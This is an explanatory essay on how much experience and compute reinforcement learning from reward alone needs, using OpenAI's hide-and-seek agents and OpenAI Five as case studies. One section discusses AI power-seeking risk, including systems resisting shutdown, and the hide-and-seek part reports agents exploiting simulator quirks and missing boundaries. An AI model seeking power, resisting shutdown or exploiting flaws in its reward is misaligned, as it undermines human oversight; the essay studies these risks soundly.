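# The sample and compute cost of strategic skill learned from reward alone

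## What learning from reward alone means and how its cost is counted

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error, without showing it correct answers. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that the actions that led to reward become more likely. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, likens the method to operant conditioning in psychology, where rewards reinforce the behaviour that produced them.

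In 2019, three projects showed what learning from reward could achieve in games. At OpenAI, simulated figures playing hide-and-seek learned to use boxes and ramps as tools. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team battle game, and DeepMind's AlphaStar, which first trained on recorded human games, reached the top ranks of the war game StarCraft II. All three needed far more practice than a person could fit into a lifetime.

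Most of the strongest AI systems now begin by learning to predict human text, but the older idea of learning from reward alone still attracts money. David Silver, who worked on AlphaStar, now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London startup that raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Kahn reports that it aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, and its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the startup has yet to publish a paper, a demonstration or a benchmark. Whether such training can work outside games is still an open question, and much of the answer depends on how many samples and how much compute it needs. How fast do these requirements grow with the task? And are they high enough to keep reinforcement learning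 from producing dangerous agents in the real world, if reward is all they learn from?

### The loop and the policy gradient

At each moment the agent receives an observation, such as the positions of nearby units, and a neural network called the policy turns what the agent has observed into probabilities over its next actions. The computer draws an action from those probabilities and the game moves on. One such cycle is an environment step (some papers write "frame" or "timestep"), and one complete attempt at the task, such as a whole game, is an episode. After each batch of play, the algorithm updates the policy and uses the new version for the next batch. In the basic version that OpenAI's *Intro to Policy Optimization* sets out, each batch is used for only one update because the calculation is valid only for data that the current policy produced. The agent then has to play again to produce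 new data, which is one reason the method needs so much experience.

The update follows the policy gradient:

g ≈ (1/N) Σ Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Aₜ

N is the number of episodes in the batch, and the sums run over those episodes and over the steps t within each. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to action aₜ in situation sₜ, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the network's weights to make that action more probable. Aₜ is the advantage, meaning how much better the action turns out than the policy's usual behaviour in that situation. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the agent normally wins 60% of games from some position, an action that raises this to 65% has an advantage of +0.05. The update then pushes up the action's log-probability in proportion to its advantage. A negative advantage makes an action less likely, and an advantage of zero adds nothing to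 the update.

Nobody knows the advantage, so the algorithm has to estimate it from what happens after each action. When the only reward comes at the end of the game (say +1 for a win and -1 for a loss), the algorithm has a single number to work from. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that a game of Dota 2 lasts about 20,000 steps. If the agent wins, the simplest form of the algorithm makes all 20,000 actions more likely, including the blunders. The blunders become less likely overall only after many games, because they occur more often in losses. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) explains that the problem gets worse over longer sequences of actions, because each result mixes the effect of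 one action with the effects of everything the agent did before and after it.

Small improvements take many games to detect. Suppose a habit raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%. A single game is close to a coin toss, so it takes about 20,000 games with the habit and another 20,000 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. Detecting an improvement of a tenth of a percentage point takes a hundred times as many. The same games can be used to judge every other habit too, so the total isn't multiplied by the number of actions, but late in training small improvements may be the only ones left to find.

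Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, point out that if the variance of the gradient rises by some factor, increasing the batch size by the same factor exactly compensates, so the agent needs that many times more experience. In their derivation and the one in *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), both of which make simplifying assumptions, the variance grows roughly in line with the horizon length, which is how far ahead the algorithm must trace an action's consequences.

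The usual remedy is a value function, a second learned function that predicts the final result from each situation, so that the algorithm can credit an action as soon as the prediction improves. Schulman and colleagues built their method on this idea, and OpenAI Five later used it. A value function reduces the variance of the gradient but adds bias, because errors in the predictions make the gradient systematically wrong. Schulman and colleagues warn that this bias can leave training stuck on a poor policy even with unlimited data.

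### How little a win or a loss can teach

Quite apart from noise, there is a ceiling on how much a result can teach. If the agent succeeds with probability p, a win/loss outcome carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question on which the odds were even.

| Chance of success, p | Bits per episode, at most | Episodes for one bit |
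|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 88 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000021 | 47,000 |

An agent that almost never succeeds learns almost nothing, because one more failure is predictable. An agent that wins 99.9% of the time also learns almost nothing, since its wins are just as predictable. Training from random weights starts with an agent that almost always fails, because a network that presses buttons at random in a long game will practically never beat a competent opponent.

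*LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, states that policy-gradient methods receive a constant amount of information per episode, however long the episode is. If a win and a loss are equally likely in a 20,000-step game, the result therefore provides at most one bit, or an average of 0.00005 bits per step.

H(p) is an upper bound on the information the reward conveys, and a network may absorb less. There are also ways to get more from training than this bound suggests. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) mentions graded scores for partial success, which can carry more than one bit, and adds that some bits are worth far more than others. An agent can also get information from its observations by learning to predict them. The implications for language models are disputed. The bound is more restrictive for an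 agent that starts from nothing because, as *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues, training must then supply every bit of the skill.

Self-play is the classic way to keep p in the useful range. The agent plays against current or past copies of itself, so its chance of winning stays near one half as it improves. OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80% of its games and older versions in the other 20%. Including older versions guards against the agent forgetting how to counter strategies that its current version no longer uses. Self-play requires a competitive task. An agent learning to mine a diamond or drive across a city has no opponent that improves along with it, so its designers have to raise p in other ways, such as starting with easier tasks or rewarding partial progress.

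### Six units for one budget

Researchers state training budgets in at least six units. Episodes, environment steps and simulated years measure experience. Simulated years add up the game time of all parallel copies at the speed a human would play. Operations measure arithmetic, often in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Researchers also report hours of wall-clock time and money.

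No fixed rate converts one of these measures into another, as two invented runs illustrate. In both, an episode lasts ten minutes and the agent acts five times a second. Run A trains a network of one million parameters (adjustable weights) in a simulator, with 10,000 copies of the game each running at 100 times human speed. Run B trains a network of 100 billion parameters on one physical robot, which runs 24 hours a day. The arithmetic uses six operations per parameter per step, a common rule of thumb, and leaves out the simulator's own compute.

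| Measure | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 100 million | 20,000 |
| Environment steps | 300 billion | 60 million |
| Time played at human speed | 1,900 years | 139 days |
| Operations | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ (0.02 petaflop/s-days) | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ (0.42 petaflop/s-days) |
| Wall-clock time | 17 hours | 139 days |

Run A uses a great many simulated years of experience but very little computation. Run B uses one five-thousandth as much experience, but takes twenty times as many operations and two hundred times as many hours. Which run costs more money depends on the price of processors and the cost of maintaining a robot for 139 days.

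Sample efficiency and compute efficiency are separate properties. A sample-efficient method reaches a given skill with little experience, and a compute-efficient one reaches it with few operations. In StarPilot, a simple shooting game, Hilton and colleagues extrapolated that an infinitely wide network would match their largest real one after about half as many environment steps, but it would need infinitely many operations. They write the total cost as proportional to (N + Nₑ)E, where N is the size of the network, E is the number of environment steps, and Nₑ is the size of a network that would cost as much to run as one environment step. In a simulator that takes little computation, Nₑ is small and most of the cost comes from running the network. With a robot or a paid human opponent, Nₑ is very large, so saving samples is worth a lot of extra computation.

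Even a single unit can be misleading. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, but OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so a count of frames is four times a count of its steps. Its "ten months" of training included only 180 days of actual training because of restarts and reverts. Not every skill takes centuries of experience to learn. Schulman and colleagues taught simulated two-legged figures to run, and to stand up from lying on the ground, with experience equivalent to one to two weeks of real time.

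### What "from reward alone" leaves out

"From scratch" means that training starts from random network weights, with no imitation of human behaviour and no pretraining. "From reward alone" is stricter, and few famous systems meet it in full. It excludes four kinds of help:

- Human games. The agent learns to copy recorded play before, or while, it learns from reward.
- Pretraining. The network first learns to predict large amounts of human text or other data.
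- Shaped rewards. Designers pay the agent for intermediate results that they believe lead to success, such as gathering gold.
- Scripted parts. Hand-written rules take some of the decisions.

An agent described as trained from scratch may still have used shaped rewards and scripts. OpenAI Five learned through self-play, but its reward included extra signals that its developers chose from their knowledge of the game and thought important for success, and hand-written logic decided the order in which its heroes bought items. Each of these aids gives the agent human knowledge that it would otherwise have had to learn from experience. The amount of training reported for an agent with such aids is therefore probably less than it would have needed with reward alone, though usually nobody has run the comparison that would show by how much.

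### Dangerous real-world agency

Dangerous real-world agency here means the ability to pursue a goal over a long time in the open world, against human resistance, in ways that could do great harm. The term is narrower than "capable AI" and does not cover motive.

The definition is close to one that Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made standard in the debate over AI risk. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) summarises it as having three parts. A worrying system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as research, persuasion or military strategy; it makes and carries out plans based on a model of the world; and it has strategic awareness, meaning that its model represents with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining power over people. Carlsmith's test for strategic awareness is whether the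 system could predict, about as accurately as a human could, what would happen if it gained more computing power or resisted being switched off.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts disagree about which combination of capabilities, and at what level, would let a system escape human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists autonomous action and planning among those capabilities. It judges that present systems still fall short, though evidence for such capabilities is growing.

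A champion Dota 2 agent already has part of this strategic skill, since it plans over 45 minutes against opponents who are trying hard to stop it. But Dota 2 has fixed rules and a clear winner, can be restarted, and can run in thousands of copies at once. Outside a game, learning from reward alone runs into every difficulty described above. A fraud that takes three months gives one result in three months, its victims cannot be reset to the day before it began, and p is close to zero for an agent with random weights. A simulator can replace the missing practice only as far as it resembles the world, including the people who resist.

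## Hide-and-seek: hundreds of millions of episodes to learn six strategies

Of the three projects from 2019, OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment was the smallest and came closest to learning from reward alone. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) placed two teams of agents in a physics simulator and rewarded one team for hiding and the other for finding them. The "autocurriculum" of the title is the series of increasingly hard problems that competing agents create for each other. The agents started from random weights and learned to build shelters, climb walls with ramps and ride on boxes, although the reward did not depend on boxes or ramps.

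### The game and its reward

Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents can move around, drag boxes and ramps, and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 40% (96 steps) the seekers cannot move and nobody receives a reward, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the objects. In each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders receive +1 if all of them are out of sight and -1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Agents also receive a penalty for straying too far from the play area. In early versions the playground had no boundaries, and according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems found unexpected solutions, the agents exploited this by running away forever.

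This reward gives much more feedback than a single win or loss at the end, but still far less than 144 bits per game, because a hider who is visible at one step is usually visible at the next. The actions that matter most come during the preparation phase, when the reward is zero. A hider who drags a box across a doorway at step 20 gets no reward for it until step 97 at the earliest, so the credit assignment problem remains.

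### How each strategy led to the next

The table shows roughly when each strategy appeared. The episode counts come from Baker and colleagues, except in the last row. That row is based on *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, in which Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) put the whole sequence at 115 billion steps and count seven phases where OpenAI counts six. The other step counts are the episode counts multiplied by 240.

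| Strategy | Team | Episodes so far | Steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | Early in training | |
| Building forts | Hiders | 25 million | 6 billion |
| Using ramps | Seekers | 100 million | 24 billion |
| Locking ramps away | Hiders | 110 million | 26 billion |
| Box surfing | Seekers | 380 million | 91 billion |
| Locking all spare boxes | Hiders | 480 million | 115 billion |

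At first the seekers learn to chase and the hiders learn to run. Once the seekers are good at chasing, running becomes a poor defence, because the whole team loses its reward if even one hider is visible. A box that happens to block a doorway now noticeably improves the hiders' reward, and the algorithm reinforces the actions that put it there. Eventually the hiders push several boxes together or against walls, lock them, and stay inside.

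Against a good fort, the seekers lose at almost every step however fast they run, so better chasing no longer gives the algorithm an advantage to reinforce. Getting over the wall does, and after another 75 million episodes the seekers learn to push a ramp against the fort and jump in. The hiders need only about 10 million episodes to learn to take the ramps to the edge of the play area during the preparation phase and lock them there. They probably learn this so quickly because they can already move and lock boxes.

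The researchers expected the sequence to end here, but some 270 million episodes later, the seekers found a way to use the locked ramps. A seeker brings a box to a ramp, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box and rides it to the fort. This "box surfing" works only because the simulator lets an agent push itself along while standing on a box and holding it, without touching the ground. The hiders respond by locking every spare box before the seekers can move.

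Box surfing took more than twice as many episodes to appear as the four earlier strategies combined. One likely reason is that it requires a chain of actions that are useless separately. Bringing a box to a ramp gains a seeker nothing unless it then climbs the ramp, moves onto the box and keeps hold of it. Box surfing is also the least useful strategy outside the simulator, because it depends on a quirk in the simulated physics.

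### The budget up to the fourth strategy

Baker and colleagues give an exact budget for their default run up to the point where the hiders lock the ramps away. The network had 1.6 million parameters, and the run took 132.3 million episodes, 31.7 billion steps and 34 hours. The two measures of experience agree:

132.3 million episodes × 240 steps = 31.75 billion steps

The 110 million in the table is rounded, so it doesn't match this run exactly. The system played about 1,080 games a second on average. A person playing one game a minute nonstop would need 250 years to play as many games as this run, and about 720 years to reach box surfing.

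The network itself required comparatively little computation. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per step, 31.7 billion steps require 3 × 10¹⁷ operations for each agent in the game, or 0.0035 petaflop/s-days. The true figure is higher because the network applies some of the same weights to every object in view, but even a hundred times as much would be less than one petaflop/s-day. Hide-and-seek therefore resembles the invented Run A of the previous section.

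### Large batches and a varied playground

The experience also had to come in large batches. The default batch held 64,000 short pieces of play, each ten steps long, so every update of the network averaged over 640,000 steps. When Baker and colleagues tried other batch sizes, larger batches greatly shortened the wall-clock time because the run needed fewer updates. Runs with 32,000 pieces per batch needed few extra episodes, but runs with 16,000 or 8,000 never converged.

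OpenAI describes this more cautiously in its own post on the experiment, which reports that the small-batch runs never reached the fourth strategy "in the allotted number of episodes". They may therefore have been very slow rather than permanently stuck. In both cases, the result fits the previous section's account of how noise in a small batch can hide the benefit of a rare action, such as pushing a ramp against a wall. Batch size matters for training such agents without a simulator, because a batch of 32,000 pieces is 320,000 steps, or 1,333 complete games if each step is counted once, and provides data for only one round of updates.

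Learning all six strategies also required a varied environment. In the default setup, the number of agents and boxes, the walls and the starting positions change from game to game. When the researchers reduced this randomisation, fewer of the six strategies appeared, and sometimes cruder ones took their place, such as hiders running about with a box as a moving shield. Small rule changes, such as making locks belong to individual agents instead of teams or changing the minimum number of long boxes, could also drastically increase the number of episodes needed. The figure of 132.3 million episodes therefore applies to one particular version of the game, which its designers had tuned.

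### What help the agents had

The hide-and-seek agents came close to learning from reward alone. They saw no human games, had no pretraining and received no reward for touching objects, but they did have other kinds of help.

Each agent directly received the positions and speeds of the objects and agents in front of it and in its line of sight, whereas a robot would first have to work these out from camera images. Dragging and locking an object were simple on/off actions, so the agents never had to learn how to grip anything.

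During training, the agents also had a value function, or critic, that received the full state of the game, including objects and opponents hidden from the agent it was evaluating. The agents did not need the critic after training. A simulator already contains this information, but for most real-world tasks nobody has a complete record of where everything is and what everyone else is doing.

### Did the skill transfer?

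Baker and colleagues tested whether agents that had built forts in hundreds of millions of hide-and-seek games had learned anything general about boxes. They continued training these agents on each of five new tasks in the same simulated world and compared them with two other groups. One group started from random weights. The other had first trained with count-based exploration, a method that rewards an agent for reaching situations it has seldom visited.

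| Task | What the agent must do | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Keep track of how many boxes have gone out of sight to the left or right | Slightly worse than count-based exploration |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it must discover, using ramps to move between rooms | Slightly better than both |
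| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a fixed cylinder | Same final reward as random weights, learned slightly more slowly |

The last row is the most striking, because the hiders' training gave them no head start in building a shelter around a cylinder, even though building shelters was what they did best. OpenAI reports that hide-and-seek training helped on many of the tasks but did not drastically improve either the final performance or the time needed to reach it. The researchers suspect that the agents' skills were "entangled", meaning that the network's ability to place a box was mixed in with everything else it had learned about the game, so further training could not easily reuse it. They conjecture that the gains came from reusing the network's way of representing objects, and that the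 other tasks would have required reusing the skills themselves.

If 132.3 million episodes had taught a general skill with tools, a more general agent would need that training only once and could then learn each new task with little more. The tests suggest that the episodes mostly taught skill at hide-and-seek, and that an agent with many abilities would have to be trained again for most of them. However, five tasks and one small network are weak evidence for a general rule. The researchers expected that more varied environments, in which agents must use the same skill in many contexts, would produce skills that transfer better.

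The comparison with count-based exploration does support competition as a source of useful behaviour. Agents rewarded only for novelty moved objects around without apparent purpose, and this got worse as the researchers gave them more details of the world to explore. Competition led agents to build shelters and use ramps because doing so helped them win.

### Faster reruns

Later teams have collected the same amount of experience much faster. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, rebuilt the experiment with OpenAI's settings and reached the fourth strategy up to five times as fast as the original. OpenAI had not disclosed its hardware, so the comparison relies only on its published times. Their fastest version also needed somewhat fewer steps, which they attribute to the network learning from fresher data.

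They then doubled the size of the playground without lengthening the game. With the same hardware, the agents took almost twice as long to learn to lock the ramps. Doubling the batch size and the hardware, to more than 15,000 processor cores and 32 A100 graphics chips, halved the training time again in one of their two setups and made little difference in the other.

Shacklett and colleagues built Madrona, a simulation engine that runs thousands of games at once on a single graphics chip. On an RTX 4090, a chip sold for gaming PCs, their version of hide-and-seek ran at 1.9 million steps a second, about 270 times as fast as OpenAI's released code on a 32-thread desktop processor. From this speed, they estimate that the full 115 billion steps would take about a day and a half on the same chip, and that forts and ramps would appear in under four hours, compared with 40 days with the older code.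 These estimates don't come from finished training runs, and they hold only if learning works as well with the very large batches that the engine needs to reach full speed.

The speed depends on giving agents object positions instead of images. Madrona's developers say the engine renders over 300,000 frames a second for simple scenes like these. At that rate, rendering a single view for each of the 31.7 billion steps would take about 29 hours, and every agent needs its own view.

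### Fewer samples, with more help

Madrona reduces the compute needed for each step but not the number of steps. To reduce that number, researchers have mostly simplified the task or given the agent more guidance.

In *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) report that their hiders learned to build shelters after 2.3 million steps. OpenAI's hiders took 25 million episodes, or 6 billion steps, not the 25 million steps the paper cites, so the gap is about 2,600-fold. But the replication used a much easier game. Its hiders trained on four levels of rising difficulty and earned a reward for blocking a door or window, the kind of hint that OpenAI left out. In a 3.3-million-step comparison without the graded levels, the hiders learned only to run away.

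*Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021) isolates the ramp trick. A single seeker earns a reward for getting into a room where a hider stays put, and it has to use a ramp to get in. With a curriculum that adjusts the difficulty as the agent improves, the seeker succeeded 99.7% of the time after 25 million steps, about a thousandth of the experience that preceded ramp use in the original experiment. Ramp use is evidently not that hard to learn when the agent practises it specifically. Much of the original training went into other things, including learning to chase and waiting for hiders who could build forts that seekers needed a ramp to enter.

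Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) made a fairer comparison in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* by keeping the competition. In a small version with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp, their method needed half as many samples as ordinary self-play to produce the first four strategies. It starts most games from positions the agents have reached before, choosing those where the value function is still changing quickly or where the two sides' predictions disagree. For example, when the hiders are learning to build a fort, many games begin with them already inside the room.

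A toy example in the same paper shows why this can help so much. Two players play rock-paper-scissors for up to n rounds, and the first player earns a reward only by winning every round. If both play at random, this happens with probability (1/3)ⁿ, or once in 59,049 games for ten rounds, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with n. If the agent can start in the last round, learn its value, and then work backward one round at a time, the number grows only linearly. Box surfing is a chain of this kind, although nobody has measured how many samples the method would save there. The method requires resetting the world to a chosen state, which is easy in a simulator and rarely possible outside one.

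In the newest attempt, *AgentGarten* (2026), agents with general knowledge from pretraining play hide-and-seek from rendered first-person views and keep written playbooks, which they revise after reflecting on their games. They also came to use shelters and ramps, and when a seeker's ramp was badly placed, the seeker moved it closer and tried again. *AgentGarten* contrasts their rapid progress with the original agents' 25 million and 100 million episodes, but the original agents had to learn from reward what the new agents already knew about walls and ramps from pretraining.

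## OpenAI Five: 45,000 years of Dota 2

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0. Like the hide-and-seek agents, it had started from random weights and learned through self-play. It played roughly 500 million games in total, close to the 480 million those agents took to reach their last strategy. But a game of Dota 2 has about 80 times as many steps as a game of hide-and-seek, and OpenAI Five's network had about 100 times as many parameters as theirs.

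### A long game with hidden information

Two teams of five play Dota 2 on a square map, with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Players make their heroes stronger with gold and experience, which they can earn by killing enemy heroes or creeps, the small computer-controlled fighters that march towards each base. A team sees only the area around its own units and buildings, so it has to guess what its opponents are doing elsewhere.

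A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acted 7.5 times a second, so a game took about 20,000 steps. Berner and colleagues compare this with about 80 moves for chess and 150 for Go. The agent chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions at an average step, depending on the hero.

Most of these actions barely affect the result, while some strategies take a whole game to work. OpenAI (2018) says that researchers, including its own, generally expected such long games to require new methods. One candidate was hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent first chooses a subgoal and then the actions that lead to it. OpenAI instead used an existing algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), at a much larger scale. PPO is a policy-gradient method that limits how much each round of updates can change the policy.

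### The training system

Four groups of machines worked in a loop. CPUs ran the games and sent the heroes' observations to the forward-pass GPUs, which ran the policy and returned actions. After every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play, each game machine sent a record of them to a second pool of GPUs, the optimisers, which calculated the policy gradient and updated the weights. Every 32 updates, the optimisers published a new version of the policy to a central store, and the forward-pass GPUs fetched it, often in the middle of a game.

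At its largest, the system used 172,800 processors to run games, 1,440 GPUs for forward passes and 1,536 optimisers. Games ran at half the speed of human play because the machines could then run slightly more than twice as many at once. A separate copy of the same network controlled each of a team's five heroes, with an extra input that identified the hero.

OpenAI Five played 20% of its games against past versions of itself. Each past version had a score that set how often it appeared, and the score fell whenever the current agent beat it, so versions that were no longer a challenge gradually stopped appearing.

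### The budget, and what it leaves out

By the time of the match against OG, training had used 770±50 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10²² operations. OpenAI (2019) reported about 45,000 years of Dota 2 experience over ten months, an average of 250 years a day. This average is over the 180 days that the system spent training.

Two rough calculations, neither of them OpenAI's own, support the figure of 45,000 years. The first converts years into steps and games:

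45,000 years × 31.6 million seconds × 7.5 steps ≈ 10¹³ steps

10¹³ steps ÷ 20,000 steps per game ≈ 500 million full-length games

The second starts from the optimisers. The policy had gone through about 220,000 versions by the time of the match, each after 32 updates, and each update used a batch of 1 to 3 million steps:

220,000 × 32 × (1 to 3 million) ≈ 0.7 to 2.1 × 10¹³ steps

The number of operations is also about what one would expect. Multiplying six operations per parameter by 159 million parameters, five heroes and 10¹³ steps gives about 5 × 10²² operations.

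The 45,000 years count each game once. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* counted an earlier version's games once for each of the five heroes on a team, which turned 180 years a day into 900. Counted that way, the 45,000 years would be 225,000.

The compute figure covers only the optimisers, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost in dollars. The forward-pass GPUs took another 30%, the processors that ran the games 30%, and overheads such as testing the remaining 10%. The whole run therefore cost about three times as much as the optimisers. The compute figure also excludes side experiments and false starts. Vanian (2019) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI declined to say how much the ten months of training cost.

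### From losing to professionals to beating the champions

In August 2018, after about 10,000 simulated years, OpenAI Five lost both its games against professionals at The International, the game's main annual tournament. OpenAI attributes its later victory over OG to eight times as much training compute. Experience grew only about 4.5-fold in the same period, but each step also took more operations because the developers had enlarged the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters three days after the second loss. The version that played OG won 99.9% of its games against the August version. This comparison somewhat favours the newer version, because they played on the latest release of the game, which the older one had never trained on.

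A system that beats one team may still have a weakness that other players could exploit, so OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Of the 3,193 teams that took part, 29 beat it, for a total of 42 losses, and nobody made it lose often. Berner and colleagues counted as wins the 3,140 games that people abandoned, sometimes before play had begun. Without those games, the win rate is still 99.0%.

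OpenAI Five also played acceptably with human teammates, although it had not trained to do so. In self-play, copies of the same network controlled every hero on the team.

### Surgery: changing the network without starting again

During the ten months, Dota 2's publisher released new versions of the game, and OpenAI's developers added heroes, items and observations that the agent had lacked. Such a change normally means training again from random weights, because the network's layers no longer have the right size. The team instead transferred the trained weights to the new network, a procedure it called surgery, and did this more than twenty times.

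The simplest case is a new observation, such as the time until certain monsters reappear. Suppose that a layer multiplies its inputs x by a matrix of weights W. The developers add the new inputs and give them weights of zero:

[W 0] · [x, new inputs] = W · x

At first the layer's output is unchanged, so the agent plays as well as before. If the new information is useful, training then changes the zero weights. Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019), in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, automated the search for weights that could be kept. In a test that added 12 observations for each hero, their method carried over 98.68% of the parameters.

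Other changes were harder. The team could not copy the agent exactly when it doubled the size of the network's memory, so it filled the new weights with random numbers small enough not to harm the agent's play. The team also had to introduce new actions gradually. When it suddenly let the agent control buyback, a payment that returns a dead hero to the game at once, the agent used it worse than the script had. The agent then began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which every player misused buyback. The team therefore allowed the new action in a few training games at first and slowly raised the share to 100%.

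Surgery saved a lot of time. Eight days before the match with OG, the project moved to a new release of Dota 2, which would have been impossible if training had to start again. Raiman and colleagues estimate that training from scratch twenty times, at two months each, would have taken 40 months instead of ten. This overstates the saving because the team would have made fewer changes if each had taken two months, as Berner and colleagues acknowledge.

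### Rerun: the same skill for a fifth of the compute

After the match, the team trained a second agent from random weights, using the final version of the game, network and code throughout. This agent, called Rerun, took 150±5 petaflop/s-days to train and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues give two end dates for the training, June 12 and July 12, 2019. July 12 must be correct, because training began on May 18 and took about two months.

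The table shows its progress in TrueSkill, a rating in which random play scores 0 and a team rated 8.3 points higher than its opponent wins about 80% of games. A simple scripted bot scores about 105, and the version that beat OG scores 254. The steps and years in the table are calculated from Rerun's batch size of 983,040 steps and its 32 updates per version.

| Day | Versions | Steps | Simulated years | TrueSkill |
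|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 15,000 | 0.5 trillion | 2,000 | 210 |
| 20 | 23,000 | 0.7 trillion | 3,100 | 232 |
| 33 | 43,000 | 1.4 trillion | 5,700 | 245 |
| 42 | 54,000 | 1.7 trillion | 7,200 | 258 |

The agent went from random play to 210 points in a little over a quarter of this experience and gained another 48 points over the rest. The later gains required far more practice per point, but an agent at 258 would beat one at 210 almost every time.

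The original run had used 820±50 petaflop/s-days by the time OpenAI switched it off, so Rerun needed less than a fifth as much. Most of the extra compute went into development. The original agent trained for months with missing observations, a smaller network, settings that the team was still testing, and rules that later changed. Rerun started with the results of that work, including a schedule for the few settings that had turned out to matter. Reaching a skill for the first time can therefore take several times as much compute as reaching it again, and a published figure may be for either. The hide-and-seek figure of 31.7 billion steps is for a single run of a finished setup, so the fair comparison is with Rerun's 1.8 trillion steps, about 55 times as many, rather than the original run's 10¹³.

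Even with a finished setup, the Divine Rapier could cause the agent's skill to decline when the team included every item from the start. A hero drops this powerful item on dying and anyone can pick it up, which probably made rewards so erratic that the agent could no longer learn to predict them. The team had added the item to the original run only late in training. When they repeated the experiment without it, the agent kept improving.

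Rerun also revealed a drawback of surgery, because the original agent had levelled off at a lower skill than the fresh one reached. Loss of plasticity would fit this result. *AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if further training improves it less effectively than it would a newly initialised one, and adds that the precise cause remains unknown. The comparison doesn't establish that this happened to OpenAI Five, because the two runs also differed in their settings and history.

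### Why the method needs fresh games

Berner and colleagues also tested how much the amount and quality of data matter. The tests used batches an eighth the size of Rerun's and covered about the first week of training, up to a TrueSkill of 175, so they provide little evidence about the later stages. Most settings had only one run.

Larger batches shortened training but used more games. With Rerun's batch size, which was eight times the baseline, the agent reached 175 points in about 2.5 times fewer updates but needed about three times as much experience in total. The speedup seemed to grow as the agent improved, and the researchers speculated that large batches might be less wasteful later in training. They estimated that Rerun would have taken five months instead of two with the smaller batch.

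Old data was surprisingly harmful. The researchers defined staleness as the number of versions between the policy that played a game and the policy learning from it. When they deliberately delayed the data, a staleness of about eight versions slowed learning significantly, even though eight versions took only a few minutes in a run of several months. Early in the project, game machines sent data only after a game ended, so the data was sometimes hours old and the updates were often useless or destructive.

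Old data can mislead the policy gradient because an action's advantage depends on what the agent does afterwards. Starting a fight may be a mistake for an early version that cannot finish one, but a good move for a version a few thousand updates later. Records of the early version's fights would then push the later one away from fighting. PPO can correct for only small differences between the two policies. OpenAI Five kept its data between zero and one version old by sending it every 34 seconds of play instead of waiting for the end of the game.

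Reusing data did not help much either. When the optimisers used each sample two or three times on average, learning could take twice as many updates. With two uses, each update needs half as many new games, so doubling the updates would leave the total number of games unchanged and double the optimisers' work. With three uses, the agent would play about a third fewer games at best. In the most extreme test, with about six uses per sample, the agent seemed to level off below 75 points, which is worse than the scripted bot. That run also had only an eighth as many games going on at once, so its data was less varied, which may account for part of the failure.

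The best result in this series came from a run that produced nearly twice as much data as it used. The optimisers drew samples at random, so even when they used each sample once on average, they used some twice and others not at all. Having more data to draw from made repeats rarer. The gain was modest, but it shows that the system was far from learning all it could from each game. In Dota 2, playing another game was easier than learning more from the last one, because processors for running games are easy to add. With physical robots or paid opponents, collecting more data would be harder than learning more from existing data.

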